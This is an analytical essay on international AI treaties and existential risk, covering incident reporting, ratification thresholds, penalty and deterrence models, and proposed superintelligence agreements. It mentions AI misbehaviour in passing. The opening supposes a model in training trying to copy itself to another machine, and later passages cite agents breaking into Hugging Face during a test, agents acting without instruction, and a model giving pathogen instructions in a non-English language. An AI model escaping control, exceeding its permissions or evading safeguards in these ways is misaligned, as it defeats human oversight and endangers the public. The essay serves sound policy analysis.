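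The nuclear model has a more serious gap for existential risk, because it covers only accidents with effects across a border. If an AI model in training tried to copy itself to another machine and a technician stopped it in time, no other country would be harmed, but other developers would urgently need to know. An AI convention should require reports of such near misses too, perhaps in a confidential form that leaves out the code and the company's name.

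A convention could require companies to tell their government within 24 hours of discovering an incident, and the government to tell the affected state and an international secretariat within another 24 hours. The first notice could be short and incomplete, with corrections later. Companies will hesitate to report if every notice leads to a fine, so penalties should fall mainly on those who report late or conceal an incident. Whistleblower protections, which help to expose hidden data centres, would also help to expose hidden incidents.

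## Getting the necessary states to join and comply

The share of the world's frontier AI development and chip production that takes place on members' territory is a better measure of an agreement on frontier AI than the number of members. A duty to report incidents, for example, protects Australia only if the United States has accepted it. Australia could join a treaty with 150 other countries, but without the United States it could still learn of the next breach from an email to a public inbox.

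### How much time each member buys

Scher and colleagues estimate that if only the United States stopped, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If China stopped too but nobody enforced the agreement elsewhere, a developer in a third country would probably catch up within a couple of years. These are rough guesses, but they measure each member's importance by the delay it adds. By that measure, countries without advanced AI matter mainly later, when developers start looking for somewhere else to work.

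A leader that stops may have somewhat longer before a rival catches up than its lead suggests. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), a working paper in economics, models a rival that is six months behind but needs 12 months to catch up, because it advances partly by copying the leader and has less left to copy as the gap closes. Both figures come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so they are assumptions rather than findings.

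In the model, a second country's membership mainly makes a longer pause possible. If both countries race, the chance of catastrophe is 80 percent. A 12-month pause cuts it to 29 percent if only the leader pauses and to 27 percent if both do. But the leader can't pause alone for more than 12 months without being overtaken, while a joint pause of 24 months cuts the risk to 7 percent. That last figure assumes that the danger ends when the first country completes its most advanced system. If the second country's development stays dangerous until it finishes too, the risk after the same pause is 79 percent.

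Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea also need to take part because of their role in chip production. None of them hosts a leading AI developer, but inspectors can't track new chips from the factory without their help.

Taiwan cannot simply ratify a UN treaty, because most governments do not recognise it as a state. Scher and colleagues point to a solution from nuclear law. Taiwan is outside the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it has said that it considers itself bound by the treaty's principles, and it admits IAEA inspectors under an agreement with the agency and the United States. A similar agreement could cover Taiwan's chip factories. China might resist, since the factories matter far more to its rivalry with the United States than Taiwan's reactors do.

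### Three rules for entry into force

The Council of Europe's convention shows that a growing list of signatures can mean little. Ten states, including the United States, and the European Union signed on the first day, according to eucrim's *Spotlight Council of Europe Convention on Artificial Intelligence*. Wahl, in *Anniversary of CoE's AI Convention*, counted 16 countries and the EU a year later. By June 2026 there were 21 signatories, almost double the original number, but China was still not among them.

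Albania, Andorra, Iceland and Liechtenstein, which the Dutch government's treaty database lists as signatories, could supply the four ratifications the convention still needs. It would then enter into force three months later with no frontier developer on its parties' territory. France's Mistral AI trains general-purpose models, but Schwab and colleagues place it below the frontier on estimated training computation.

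Kyoto combined its emissions threshold of 55 percent with a minimum of 55 countries. The United States accounted for about 36 percent of industrialised countries' emissions in 1990, and Russia for about 17. Once the Americans had refused, all the others together could reach only

100 − 36 − 17 = 47 percent

without Russia, which is why the protocol had to wait for it.

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 cannot enter into force until 44 named states ratify it, all of which took part in the negotiations and had nuclear power or research reactors. More than 170 countries have ratified, but at the end of 2023 nine of the 44 were not among them. China, Egypt, Iran, Israel and the United States had signed without ratifying, India, North Korea and Pakistan had never signed, and Russia had withdrawn its ratification. The treaty has had some success even so. Its monitoring stations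 operate, and only North Korea is known to have tested a nuclear weapon between 2000 and 2025. But its on-site inspections cannot begin until it is in force.

| Treaty | Rule | Can it take effect without the key states? | Who can block it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Council of Europe AI convention | 5 ratifications, 3 by member states | Yes, without any frontier developer's home state | No single state |
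| Kyoto Protocol | 55 states, with 55 percent of industrialised countries' 1990 emissions | Yes, and it did so without the United States | Russia, once the United States had refused |
| Test ban treaty | All 44 named states | No | Any of the 44 |

Changing the threshold for a treaty to take effect would not solve the problem, because any rule that guarantees a state's participation also gives that state a veto. Suppose, for illustration, that the United States had 70 percent of the computing power used for frontier training, China 20 percent and all other states 10 percent. A treaty that required ratification by states with 60 percent of that power could take effect without China. If it required 85 percent, it would need both countries, and either could block it.

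Drafters can still limit which provisions a state can block by refusing to ratify. Duties to report incidents, register chips and protect whistleblowers are useful even if some states do not join, so they could take effect after a handful of ratifications. A ceiling on training could wait until both the United States and China had ratified. The list of indispensable states should also be short, because the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty's list of 44 gave a veto to many countries that had never planned to build a bomb.

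The Treaty of Tlatelolco of 1967, which established Latin America's nuclear-weapon-free zone, set demanding conditions for entry into force but let each state waive them and be bound at once. Most did, and the treaty was operating among them decades before Cuba, the last country in the region, joined in 2002. A similar waiver in an AI treaty would suit countries that might host data centres but have no frontier developer. The United States or China would be much less likely to use it, because it would mean stopping alone.

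### Broad but shallow, or narrow but deep

The economist Scott Barrett studied why states join environmental treaties when nobody can force them to. He contrasted broad but shallow treaties, which require little of many countries, with narrow but deep ones, which require a lot of a few. A simplified version of his model shows why it is hard for a treaty to be both broad and deep.

Suppose 100 countries can each restrain a dangerous activity. Restraint costs a country 10 and gives every country, including itself, a benefit of 4. If all 100 took part, each would gain

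100 × 4 − 10 = 390

Suppose each country that acts pays 10 and gives every country, including itself, a benefit of 4. No country will act alone, because it would pay 10 for a benefit of 4. If three countries act under a treaty, each gains 3 × 4 − 10 = 2. None of them will leave, because the other two would then each be paying 10 for a benefit of 8 and would stop as well. But a fourth country gets a benefit of 12 for nothing by staying out and would get only 16 − 10 = 6 by joining, so the treaty stops at three members.

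If the benefit is 0.11 instead of 4, restraint by 90 countries is worth only 9.9 to each of them. The treaty therefore needs 91 members before they gain from it, and every one of the 91 is essential. It will attract 30 times as many members as the other treaty, but even if all 100 countries joined, each would gain only 1.

A shallow treaty is sometimes the better choice for pollution, because a small cut by everyone can be worth more than a large cut by three countries. It is a poor choice for existential risk, because one uncontrolled AI system may be enough to cause a catastrophe. Few countries can build such a system today, so a treaty among them could cover nearly all of the relevant activity. However, a country that stays out may gain more than the safety provided by the members' pause, since it can use that pause to overtake them. The model leaves out this additional incentive.

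High compliance, like high membership, can overstate what a treaty achieves. Scholars such as Abram and Antonia Chayes had observed that states usually keep their treaties and that breaches mostly come from unclear rules or a lack of administrative capacity. In 1996 the political scientists George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom replied that states often comply because the treaty requires little more than they would have done anyway. They argued that a treaty that requires larger changes makes cheating more attractive, so it needs stronger enforcement.

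The EU's ratification of the Council of Europe convention fits their argument, since the AI Act already met the convention's requirements. The Chayeses' explanation still applies to a country that lacks the staff to keep a chip register. Such a country needs training and money more than punishment. The explanation does not fit a government that secretly trains a model above an agreed ceiling. Judging a treaty's record requires estimating what its members would have built without it and comparing that with what they did build.

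### How large a penalty has to be

Suppose a state gains G if it cheats and nobody finds out. Others detect the breach with probability p. If they do so in time, the state loses the gain and also suffers a penalty S. Cheating is then unattractive if the expected penalty exceeds the expected gain:

p × S > (1 − p) × G

which means

S > G × (1 − p) ÷ p

At the 0.76 chance of detection calculated earlier for four independent methods, S must exceed about 0.32 times G (0.24 ÷ 0.76). The earlier inequality, p × C > G, gave a threshold of about 1.3 times G, on the assumption that a cheat who was caught kept the gain. The two thresholds differ by exactly G, the value of stopping the project before it succeeds.

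| Chance of timely detection | Penalty needed, as a multiple of the gain |
|---|---|
| 0.10 | 9.0 |
| 0.30 | 2.3 |
| 0.49 | 1.04 |
| 0.76 | 0.32 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 |

A state that plans to cheat will choose the method inspectors are least likely to detect. Baker and colleagues therefore treat the system's overall chance of detection as roughly that of its weakest part, setting aside complications such as several small breaches at once. If inspectors would find a secret facility with probability 0.76 but forbidden work in a declared data centre with probability 0.4, the overall chance is 0.4, and the penalty has to be 1.5 times the gain from cheating to deter it.

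The penalty need not be a fine or an embargo. In Gan's model, a country that discovers a breach restarts its own development, and the cheat loses the benefits of the agreement. Cooperation is worth 2.5 to each country, an undetected breach 3.2 and a renewed race 1.0. So cheating gains 0.7 and getting caught costs 1.5, and a detection chance of

0.7 ÷ (0.7 + 1.5) ≈ 0.32

is enough to deter. Gan chose these values for illustration, and no evidence supports them in particular. The result also concerns the decision to cheat. If a government tried anyway at that level of monitoring, it would succeed about two times in three. A treaty against an existential danger would need a much higher chance of detection than deterrence alone requires, because some government may miscalculate.

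### A deterrent that weakens during a pause

Gan mainly argues that cheating gets harder to deter as a pause goes on. If countries keep installing chips, a country that cheats later has more computing power and can finish sooner, so the others have less time to find the project and respond. In his example, the rival needs 12 months to catch up if it cheats at the start of the pause, 8.6 months if it cheats after a year, and 5.7 months if it cheats after two.

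If inspection effort stayed constant, the chance of finding the breach in time would fall from 32 percent at the start to about 17 percent after two years. Governments could double their effort to compensate, but in the example they would refuse to pay for it after month 18.9. If inspections cost half as much, the agreement would hold until month 31.8, and if they cost twice as much, it could not start. These dates depend on the invented payoffs, but they suggest that Plan A, the proposed agreement between the United States and China, should include an explanation of how it would survive a five-year pause.

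Limiting new chips would address the cause directly. The draft by Scher and colleagues lets its governing council cap annual production, so that factories can replace old chips without stockpiling enough for a sudden breakout. If total computing power stopped growing, the time to respond in Gan's model would stop shrinking. Chip companies would lose much revenue, and growing services that use existing models would have to compete for a fixed supply.

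The model also gives a reason to negotiate before the rivals become more equal. A follower six months behind the leader, but with as much computing power, would catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring.

### When the winner expects to escape, or to die

The penalty inequality assumes that somebody can still impose the penalty. A government may believe that the first country to build superintelligence will be too powerful to punish. Detection then matters only if it comes early enough for others to stop the project. If half of the detections in the 0.76 case come too late, the probability of timely detection is 0.38, and the penalty must be 1.6 times the gain instead of 0.32 times. A government that is sure it would finish first expects an enormous gain and puts the probability of timely detection at zero, so no threatened penalty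 will deter it.

The best remedy is to detect cheating and respond to it quickly. In Gan's example, if governments need two months to restart their own programmes, the agreement fails after month 10.9 instead of month 18.9. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), which concerns security devices built into AI chips, adds that with monitoring in nearly real time, a cheating government might have only hours to do something decisive. That would make cheating much less tempting, but the devices have to work even if the government that owns the chips tries to defeat them.

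A government that thinks winning could kill it may see no gain in cheating at all. How much danger that takes depends on the stakes. Let V be the value of a superintelligence that stays under control, L the loss from one that does not, and q the chance of losing control. The gain from cheating successfully is then

G = (1 − q) × V − q × L

If the loss is ten times as large as the prize, G turns negative once q exceeds 1/11 (about 9 percent). For a government that puts q at 1 percent, G is still almost nine-tenths of the prize. Persuading it that q is 10 percent would do more to lower G than any penalty in the table.

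But fear of catastrophe also makes the threat to resume racing less believable. When Gan puts his scenario's risks into the model, the leader would rather keep waiting than answer a breach with a race that has an 80 percent chance of catastrophe. The threat becomes believable only after about six months of safety research, and the agreement then holds only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. In a milder case, where a race carries a 28 percent risk, the threat is believable from the start, but cooperation is worth so little that the agreement lasts barely a few days.

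The worst pairing for a treaty is a government that is frightened of advanced AI and one that is confident about it, because the confident government may cheat and expect no response. The treaty therefore needs penalties that the frightened government would still carry out. Cutting off chip supplies and shutting down a data centre are two such penalties, since neither requires anyone to train a more dangerous model.

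### Benefits, trade and a compliance fund

Scholefield and colleagues review several ways to make membership attractive. A joint laboratory could pool money and researchers. Sharing AI tools with countries that have none could attract those countries, and might also appeal to leading states that want larger markets. Robert Trager and others have proposed an international organisation to certify that states meet common standards. To keep its certificate, a state would have to restrict trade in AI products with uncertified states.

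These inducements mostly work on countries other than the United States and China, the two that matter most. The United States does not need help to obtain AI, but it could want a treaty to restrain China. China is largely in the same position, though it might also value access to American chips. If both adopted Trager's rule, most other governments would have a strong reason to join. If only one did, two trading blocs could form, each with its own standards.

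A fund like the Montreal Protocol's could help bring in the remaining states. The protocol's members agreed in 1990 to pay developing countries' extra costs of compliance, and China and India joined within the next two years. An AI fund could pay for incident teams, chip registers and access to monitored computing. Payments should depend on states carrying out specific duties, such as admitting inspectors and refusing to host unlicensed developers, because otherwise most of the money would go to governments that gave up nothing.

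Scher and colleagues rely more on controlling access to chips. Under their draft, members can normally buy AI chips from one another, but sales to outsiders are normally refused. Selling chip-making equipment, even to another member, requires the council's unanimous approval, because a country could otherwise join, build its own chip industry and leave. Outsiders could still rent computing power from monitored data centres, although members could withdraw that access too.

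This would be a strong incentive for countries such as Brazil or Saudi Arabia. It would be weaker for China, which has its own growing chip industry, and each year of export controls gives China another reason to expand it. The threat would not work against the United States unless Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands were willing to cut off their most important ally.

### Penalties in the superintelligence agreement

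Under the same draft, a government accused of a breach must acknowledge the complaint within 36 hours and give an explanation within five days. If the council finds a violation, it can order more monitoring, require the state to give up hardware, call for sanctions or recommend "protective actions".

The council starts with two members, the United States and China. Its decisions to act and challenge inspections both require consensus, so either country could block a finding against itself or an inspection of its own sites. Drafters could fix this by excluding the accused state from the vote. With only two members, that would leave the accuser as the sole judge, so the council would also need members that both sides trusted.

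As written, the main check on the two leading powers is the clause that lets any member take protective actions without the council's prior approval. These actions include cyberattacks on AI projects, chip seizures and military strikes on data centres. They should be a last resort and proportionate to the danger, and the attacker must publish its reasons and the conditions under which it will stop. Other members promise not to treat a justified action as aggression, and the council reviews each action afterwards.

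Scher and colleagues cite the Stuxnet cyberattack on Iran's uranium centrifuges and the Israeli and American air strikes on Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. A strike on a Chinese or American data centre would be far more dangerous, so the threat of one is least believable against the states most able to build superintelligence.

The legal basis is also doubtful. The draft is based on Article 51 of the UN Charter, which preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". Most governments would find it hard to describe a training run as an armed attack. Members can agree not to retaliate against one another, but a treaty cannot remove the rights of a state that never joined. The Charter also prevails over other treaties when they conflict.

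A state that left the agreement would still risk attack. It must give 12 months' notice and, during that time, hand over or disable its large groups of chips and its chip-making equipment. A government that left in order to race would be unlikely to comply. North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and built nuclear weapons despite UN sanctions. Scher and colleagues mention stronger measures they left out of the draft, such as switches that let the United States and China permanently disable each other's data centres, or chips that stop working unless several countries renew their licences.

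Licences are better than a permanent switch. They take effect without a bombing raid, and a government that withheld one by mistake could renew it, whereas a permanent switch might destroy valuable computers in an unrelated dispute. But every country would worry that a rival could shut down its economy, so licences should cover only chips in facilities capable of large training runs.

### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

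*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, proposes relying on such threats without waiting for a treaty. It calls the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, a name modelled on mutual assured destruction. Each state holds back from a bid for AI dominance because it expects its rivals to sabotage the project. The rivals might begin with spying and covert cyberattacks on a training run, and in the extreme case they would bomb the data centre.

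Threatening to sabotage dangerous AI projects is attractive because it requires nobody's consent. It can deter a state that refuses every treaty, and the American objection to international authority over AI doesn't matter. The threat also suits a government that fears superintelligence too much to resume racing, since sabotage slows development. Hendrycks and his co-authors argue that this form of deterrence already exists in outline, because large data centres are easy to find and hard to defend.

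Critics doubt that deterrence would be stable. Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND questioned the comparison with nuclear deterrence in March 2025. A nuclear attack is unmistakable and retaliation would certainly be devastating, whereas progress towards superintelligence is gradual and a cyberattack may only delay a project that has copies of its work elsewhere. David Abecassis, who co-wrote the superintelligence agreement, argued the same year that deterrence would need much clearer red lines and better ways to see whether a rival had crossed them.

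Deterrence by sabotage depends on naming the dangerous activity and detecting breaches, so rivals still need an understanding with each other. Without one, a government might attack a harmless project or overlook a dangerous one. The threat of sabotage also encourages states to scatter their chips and move them underground, which would make later inspections harder. If governments rely on sabotage, they should at least tell each other which activities would provoke it. A treaty could then keep sabotage as the final penalty, after inspections and export controls had failed, and make its mistaken use less likely.

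### What middle powers can do without the United States and China

Schwab and colleagues write that a country without a frontier developer has to govern models "built elsewhere, by companies it cannot license or tax". They discuss the analyst Anton Leicht's argument that these countries overestimate their influence. He thinks international agreements can't bind an American government that treats control over its own AI industry as a strategic necessity, and that middle powers should concentrate on how people use AI within their own borders.

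Their most obvious source of influence is their markets. The EU, Japan, South Korea and the United Kingdom could together refuse to admit a model unless its developer had submitted it to independent tests. Researchers disagree about how much such rules affect models sold elsewhere. Some argue that a company can sell the same model everywhere and give Europeans more paperwork, which costs it little. Others argue that some European safety measures change the model itself, and that a separate version for each market would be expensive. A joint rule should require changes to the model or its training, because companies can easily confine paperwork to one market.

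Market rules would still leave a large gap, because a company could train a dangerous system and use it internally without offering it for sale. American retaliation could also make governments hesitate, and a developer might rather lose a small market than delay its most important project.

Middle powers could also strengthen their own AI laws before any global agreement. In the twenty jurisdictions that Schwab and colleagues examined, rules forbid particular uses of AI nearly four times as often as they forbid particular capabilities. Almost none of the public bodies that evaluate models can act on what they find. Parliaments could give those bodies the power to keep a model off the market and require developers that sell in their countries to report serious incidents.

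The countries in the chip supply chain have more direct influence. The Netherlands could sell new chip-printing machines only to buyers who accept inspections, and South Korea could do the same for fast memory. Either country would lose business and invite American or Chinese pressure if it acted alone. They could resist that pressure more easily by acting together with Taiwan and Japan, though all four depend on the United States for their security. The more realistic step is to start recording where new chips go, since most buyers could tolerate this and any later treaty would need the records.

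Finally, middle powers could prepare an agreement that the United States and China can join quickly. They could train inspectors, test monitoring equipment in their own data centres and agree on a format for incident reports. They could also offer to host computing facilities that neither the United States nor China fully controls, so that a country that broke the agreement would lose access to them. Their own treaty on these subjects could take effect years before the two countries join. It could include the ceiling on training but suspend it until both ratify.

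## Judging whether a call for cooperation would lower existential risk

Middle powers could bring a treaty into force but suspend its ceiling on training until the United States and China ratified. Supporters of broad cooperation would see the beginnings of a working institution, while critics would see another agreement that let every frontier developer carry on as before. Both would be right at first, but they would disagree about whether the treaty would eventually constrain those developers.

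### The case for broad cooperation

Guterres told the Global Dialogue in July that when countries agree on how to test AI systems and assign responsibility for them, "safety travels with the technology", according to a United Nations press release. Costa Rica offered the Dialogue a practical version of this idea, asking for shared terminology, comparable risk classes and compatible incident reports before the 2027 meeting, according to a United Nations transcript.

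Shared testing would produce evidence that no single country has. Just before the Bridgetown summit, the UN's scientific panel published a brief on building AI capacity that stressed the value of countries testing AI systems in their own languages. Models perform far worse and can be less safe in many languages, from African languages to Caribbean creoles, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). A model that refuses in English to explain how to grow a pathogen might explain it in another language, and local testers are the people most likely to notice. Such testing would help against misuse, but much less against a system that turns on its developer during training, because foreign testers would not have seen it yet.

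A second hope is that working together on science builds trust, which is why Balakrishnan wanted to start there. Governments that trust each other need fewer inspectors, so trust would make an agreement cheaper. But arms control between rivals has usually relied on inspection because trust was missing, and Scher and colleagues give the same reason for making verification central to their proposed agreement. The trust that matters most is also between Washington and Beijing, and a meeting of 193 states is an unlikely place to build it.

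The argument from legitimacy is stronger. *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Camelli and de Mooij, 2026), a New York University paper that Norway helped to fund, counts 118 countries outside the existing international initiatives on AI. Guterres noted that 111 of the countries at the July Dialogue had never before joined any discussion of the subject. If two powers wrote the rules alone, these countries might see them as a cartel protecting its lead. They would then have little reason to turn away developers trying to escape the limits, or to stop smuggled chips at their ports. A say in the rules and a share of the benefits would give them a reason to do both.

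Legitimacy of this kind matters most after the leading powers have accepted a limit. Before that, poorer countries have some influence as customers. Mottley said in Bridgetown that sellers should have to let buyers cut off an AI model in an emergency, as a condition of sale. Barbados could protect its banks that way, but the model would keep running everywhere else.

The last argument is that standing institutions let governments act quickly after a shock. Camelli and de Mooij argue that fields such as climate change and pandemic preparedness advanced only when states gathered scattered initiatives into one framework with annexes, and they propose the same for AI. Climate is an awkward example because emissions kept rising after states adopted a framework convention. Chernobyl is a better one. The IAEA had existed for almost 30 years when the reactor exploded, and within five months states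 adopted a convention requiring them to notify each other of accidents. However, they did not adopt a convention on the safety of the reactors themselves until 1994, eight years after the accident.

AI had its own shock in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test. By late November the response consisted of declarations, a voluntary accord and plans for talks. Supporters of broad cooperation can fairly reply that no AI equivalent of the IAEA was already in place. But their argument also depends on people surviving the shock, so it applies much better to catastrophic risk than to existential risk.

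### The case against

Anthony Aguirre heads the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that campaigns against extreme risks from technology. In *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*, Aguirre (2026) welcomed the September appeals for coordination and capacity-building but thought the situation too urgent for appeals. He wanted every country to license AI systems before development and again before release, make executives criminally liable for serious harm, halt work on AI that improves itself, and shut unsafe companies out of its market. Countries could do all this without a treaty, but if a country has no frontier developer, only the market exclusion and perhaps the liability would affect the companies building frontier systems.

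Andrea Miotti, who drafted the 2023 compute cap and runs the campaign group ControlAI, goes further. He writes in the magazine Persuasion that an international ban on superintelligence is the only solution, and that export controls and pre-release tests are far too weak.

Critics of broad cooperation object first that large groups settle on what everyone already accepts. One example is the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration* (2023), which the United States and China both endorsed. Its signatories resolved to build their own risk-based policies, "collaborating as appropriate" and recognising that their approaches might differ, which is too vague a promise for any government to break. This fits Poirier and Hoffman's explanation for the poor record of large treaties, that negotiators weaken a text until nobody objects. Parties can still strengthen a weak agreement later, as they did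 with the Montreal Protocol, but that treaty gave them a specific limit to tighten and a procedure for tightening it, and the Bletchley Declaration has neither.

The second objection is that talking uses up time. The Global Dialogue lasts two days a year, its mandate excludes negotiation, and the UN gave it no new money from the regular budget, according to Camelli and de Mooij. Even so, it is hard to show that the Dialogue delays anything. American and Chinese officials agreed on their own talks in the same week as the General Assembly's speeches. The main obstacle to a strict agreement is that states are unwilling, and cancelling the Dialogue would not change that. The objection does apply to small foreign ministries that have only one AI specialist.

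Delay is dangerous whatever its cause, because better algorithms and chips make an agreement harder to verify each year. Miotti thinks monitoring could become impossible within a few years.

Finally, declarations can let governments claim to have acted even as they lose interest in the most capable AI models. G7 leaders adopted nine declarations at their June 2026 summit in France, including one on a safer digital space for minors. According to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, the declarations did not mention the Hiroshima AI Process, the G7's voluntary scheme for developers of advanced AI, although ministers had updated its reporting framework the month before.

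The little evidence from 2026 suggests that weak texts do not crowd out strong ones. The Finnish–Norwegian call for control of frontier models had the support of 22 countries in September. By November, after two more months of summits and softer appeals, it had the support of 32 countries and the European Commission, according to Head Topics' *UN Secretary-General to Host AI Safety Summit in Barbados*. Critics are right that general calls restrain nobody, but they have not shown that such calls prevent stronger agreements. A case of a government citing a declaration as its reason for refusing a limit would be evidence that they do.

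### People who reject the test

Some people would not judge an AI agreement by existential risk. Major figures in Silicon Valley and the White House dismiss the Future of Life Institute's work as "AI doomerism" that would slow innovation and hand the lead to China, according to Dawn's *Left, right and faithful unite to demand human control over AI*. Others suspect that talk of superintelligence helps companies advertise their products, and Castanet's *Prince Harry, Meghan join call for ban on development of AI 'superintelligence'* raises the same question about the 2025 statement.

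Sceptics who call the risk of extinction "speculative" are right that nobody can calculate its probability. Common Dreams' *Facing Up to the Existential Risk of Unaligned AI* reports that Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10 percent, but this is a personal judgement and he gave no calculation for it. Still, "speculative" is too dismissive after the summer of 2026, when AI agents acted against real targets without anyone's instruction. That is one part of the route to loss of control. The rest, in which nobody can stop them, remains a forecast. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, who signed the 2025 statement, described it as merely "a proposal to require adequate safety measures", which a sceptic could accept without expecting extinction.

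Others think present harms deserve the attention. In *Governments must act now*, The Elders, a group of former world leaders, list surveillance, discrimination, disinformation and data centres' use of electricity and water, and want AI safety to include social, political and economic effects. Gill made a related point before the Bridgetown summit, telling Goldberg in *A Summit in Barbados Offers an Opportunity for Global Cooperation* that risks arise wherever people deploy AI without safeguards, not only at the frontier.

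This is a good reason not to treat the five conditions as a measure of an agreement's overall worth. A woman who wins back her housing benefit under the Council of Europe convention has gained from a text that does little to reduce the risk of extinction. But the two concerns compete less than the argument implies. The Elders have themselves called AI's rate of progress an existential threat and asked for an institution modelled on those that govern nuclear technology. Incident reports, whistleblower protection and liability would help with both kinds of harm. The two concerns do compete when negotiators have time for only one protocol, or when a government uses the broad meaning of "safety" to justify signing an agreement that leaves out frontier AI.

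Governments can reject the test without disputing that AI is dangerous, because they may fear a rival's control over AI more than they fear the AI. Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI in September. Russia, which sponsored the Second Committee draft, sees no reason for further restrictions on military AI, according to 72news.ru. China calls for restrictions, but Balakrishnan warned that it blames a century of humiliation on missing the industrial revolution and does not intend to miss this one, The Straits Times reported. It might therefore refuse a ceiling that froze an American lead. A better scientific report probably would not ease the fear of a rival's control, though an agreement among equals might.

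### The five conditions applied

The table assesses what each text would do if states adopted it as written. "Partly" means that the text goes some way towards meeting the condition but leaves a gap that a determined government could use. Since nobody knows when a dangerous system will arrive, the last column covers only whether the text could take effect quickly.

The Bridgetown row combines the summit's Call to Action with the framework that Guterres asked states to discuss. According to allAfrica, the framework would include shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, clear standards, basic transparency, independent evaluation and oversight of advanced models, and help for countries that need it.

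| Text | Names the dangerous activity | Binds those able to do it | Makes breaches detectable | Makes them costly | Takes effect quickly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Council of Europe convention | No: each state chooses which uses to ban, if any | No: can start without the US or China, and each state chooses its measures for companies | No: states report on themselves | No: no penalties | Partly: four ratifications short, then a three-month wait |
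| Singapore's proposal | Partly: limits on autonomous systems, with the nuclear button as the only example | No: an invitation to explore options | Partly: tests before deployment, perhaps a body like the IAEA | No: no penalties | No: no date |
| Bridgetown Call | No: "safety measures" without a definition | No: an appeal | Partly: independent evaluation, still to be discussed | No: no penalties | No: a target for a framework, but no duties |
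| Second Committee draft | No: no limits, and no military uses | No: not legally binding | No: no monitoring of developers | No: no penalties | No: a December vote, but no duty to start |
| CIGI framework with safety protocol | Partly: a ban on "unacceptable risk", with the boundary left to a council | Partly: states must control everyone under them, but the US and China need not join | Partly: an agency monitors, with methods still to be developed | No: an adjudicator, but no set penalties | Partly: the safety protocol comes early, but both treaties need ratification |
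| Superintelligence agreement | Yes: numerical limits on training | Yes: the US and China lead it | Partly: chip registers and inspections, but small sites and research can escape | Partly: sanctions and sabotage, but either leading power can block the council | Partly: limits in the main treaty, but no government has adopted it |

No text meets all five conditions. The marks should not be added up, because failing any one condition undermines the whole agreement. The CIGI protocol partly meets four conditions, but it has no penalty, so it would not deter a government that expected to gain by cheating. Adding a penalty would improve the protocol more than strengthening it on any of the other four conditions.

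Some of these marks are debatable. The Council of Europe convention gets a "no" in the first column because a state can comply without applying the duty to weigh severe risks to a model that helps people design pathogens. A lawyer who thinks the duty could cover such a model might give the convention a "partly". The superintelligence agreement is not marked down for presenting its limits as best guesses, though a stricter judge might do so, because an official can apply a guessed number without waiting for a council to define a term like "unacceptable risk".

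The marks show how much drafting remains, so a speech can be assessed against the same conditions as a treaty, though this may seem unfair. Balakrishnan was not drafting a treaty, and Gill said before the Bridgetown summit that the proposed framework was neither a treaty nor a regulation. By that measure, Singapore's proposal does rather well for a few minutes of a 20-minute speech, since it mentions limits and a checking institution, whereas the Russian draft has 13 points and meets none of the conditions.

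### Do the strictest texts have the least support?

The Second Committee draft has the most government support of these proposals, with 79 votes, but meets none of the criteria. The Council of Europe convention has 21 signatories and one ratification, and no government has adopted the CIGI framework or the superintelligence agreement. Scher and colleagues believe their agreement would be technically sufficient if states implemented it today, but acknowledge that the political will does not exist. Miotti also sees minimal appetite in Washington for international cooperation.

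The obvious explanation is that a specific limit has identifiable losers. A developer that plans to train above 10^24 FLOP knows exactly what it would have to give up under the superintelligence agreement and will lobby against it, whereas nobody loses anything from "shared safety measures". This is probably most of the explanation for the United States and China.

What a text requires can't fully explain how much support it gets. Researchers wrote both of the strictest texts, and no government has had to vote on either, so they lack support partly because nobody has formally asked for it. The Russian draft demanded little and still drew 57 opponents, while the Finnish–Norwegian declaration gained signatures despite asking for binding oversight, so the sponsor evidently matters too. However, a country with no frontier developer gives up little by signing that declaration.

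Support outside governments is broader. More than 150 lawmakers in the UK and Canada have warned of an extinction-level threat and called for binding limits, according to Miotti, and the signatories of the 2025 statement range from the former Trump adviser Steve Bannon to the Democratic foreign policy expert Susan Rice. But signing a petition commits people to very little, and drafters would learn far more about support for a strict limit from a recorded vote on a draft that contained a numerical limit.

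### Treaty schedules and AI forecasts

If AI talks opened in January 2027 and moved at the pace of earlier treaties, limits would come into force between 2031 and 2041. Whether that is soon enough depends on forecasts that differ by more than 20 years.

Jacob Coxon, who worked at OpenAI and Anthropic before resigning in September 2026, said the danger could rise dramatically as soon as 2027 or 2028, when AI systems may be able to do AI research themselves. He added that some people in the field expect that change within six months, according to Common Dreams. Forecasts for artificial general intelligence (AGI) are later. In July 2026, users of the forecasting site Metaculus predicted that the first general AI system would arrive in October 2032. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports a median forecast of 2050 from a panel of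 experts, based on a demanding definition of AGI and the assumption that it arrives this century.

These forecasts concern different events, and none gives the date of an uncontrollable system. They can still stand in for early, middling and late views of when a limit would be needed. Suppose somebody thinks the dangerous system is as likely as not to exist within m years, and that the chance of its arrival is the same every year. A treaty that takes t years is then in time with probability

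(1/2)^(t ÷ m)

For the early view, the table treats the end of 2028 as the even-odds date, which is stronger than what Coxon said.

| Even-odds date for the dangerous system | Tobacco schedule, 4.3 years | Ozone schedule, 7 years | Climate schedule, 14 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2028 | 22% | 9% | Under 1% |
| October 2032 | 59% | 43% | 18% |
| January 2050 | 88% | 81% | 66% |

A framework-first route is therefore a reasonable main plan for someone who expects the danger around the middle of the century. If the Metaculus date is right, the route has roughly even odds of succeeding on the two faster schedules and poor odds on the slowest. For someone who takes 2028 seriously, it can only be a supplement, because even the fastest schedule would probably fail.

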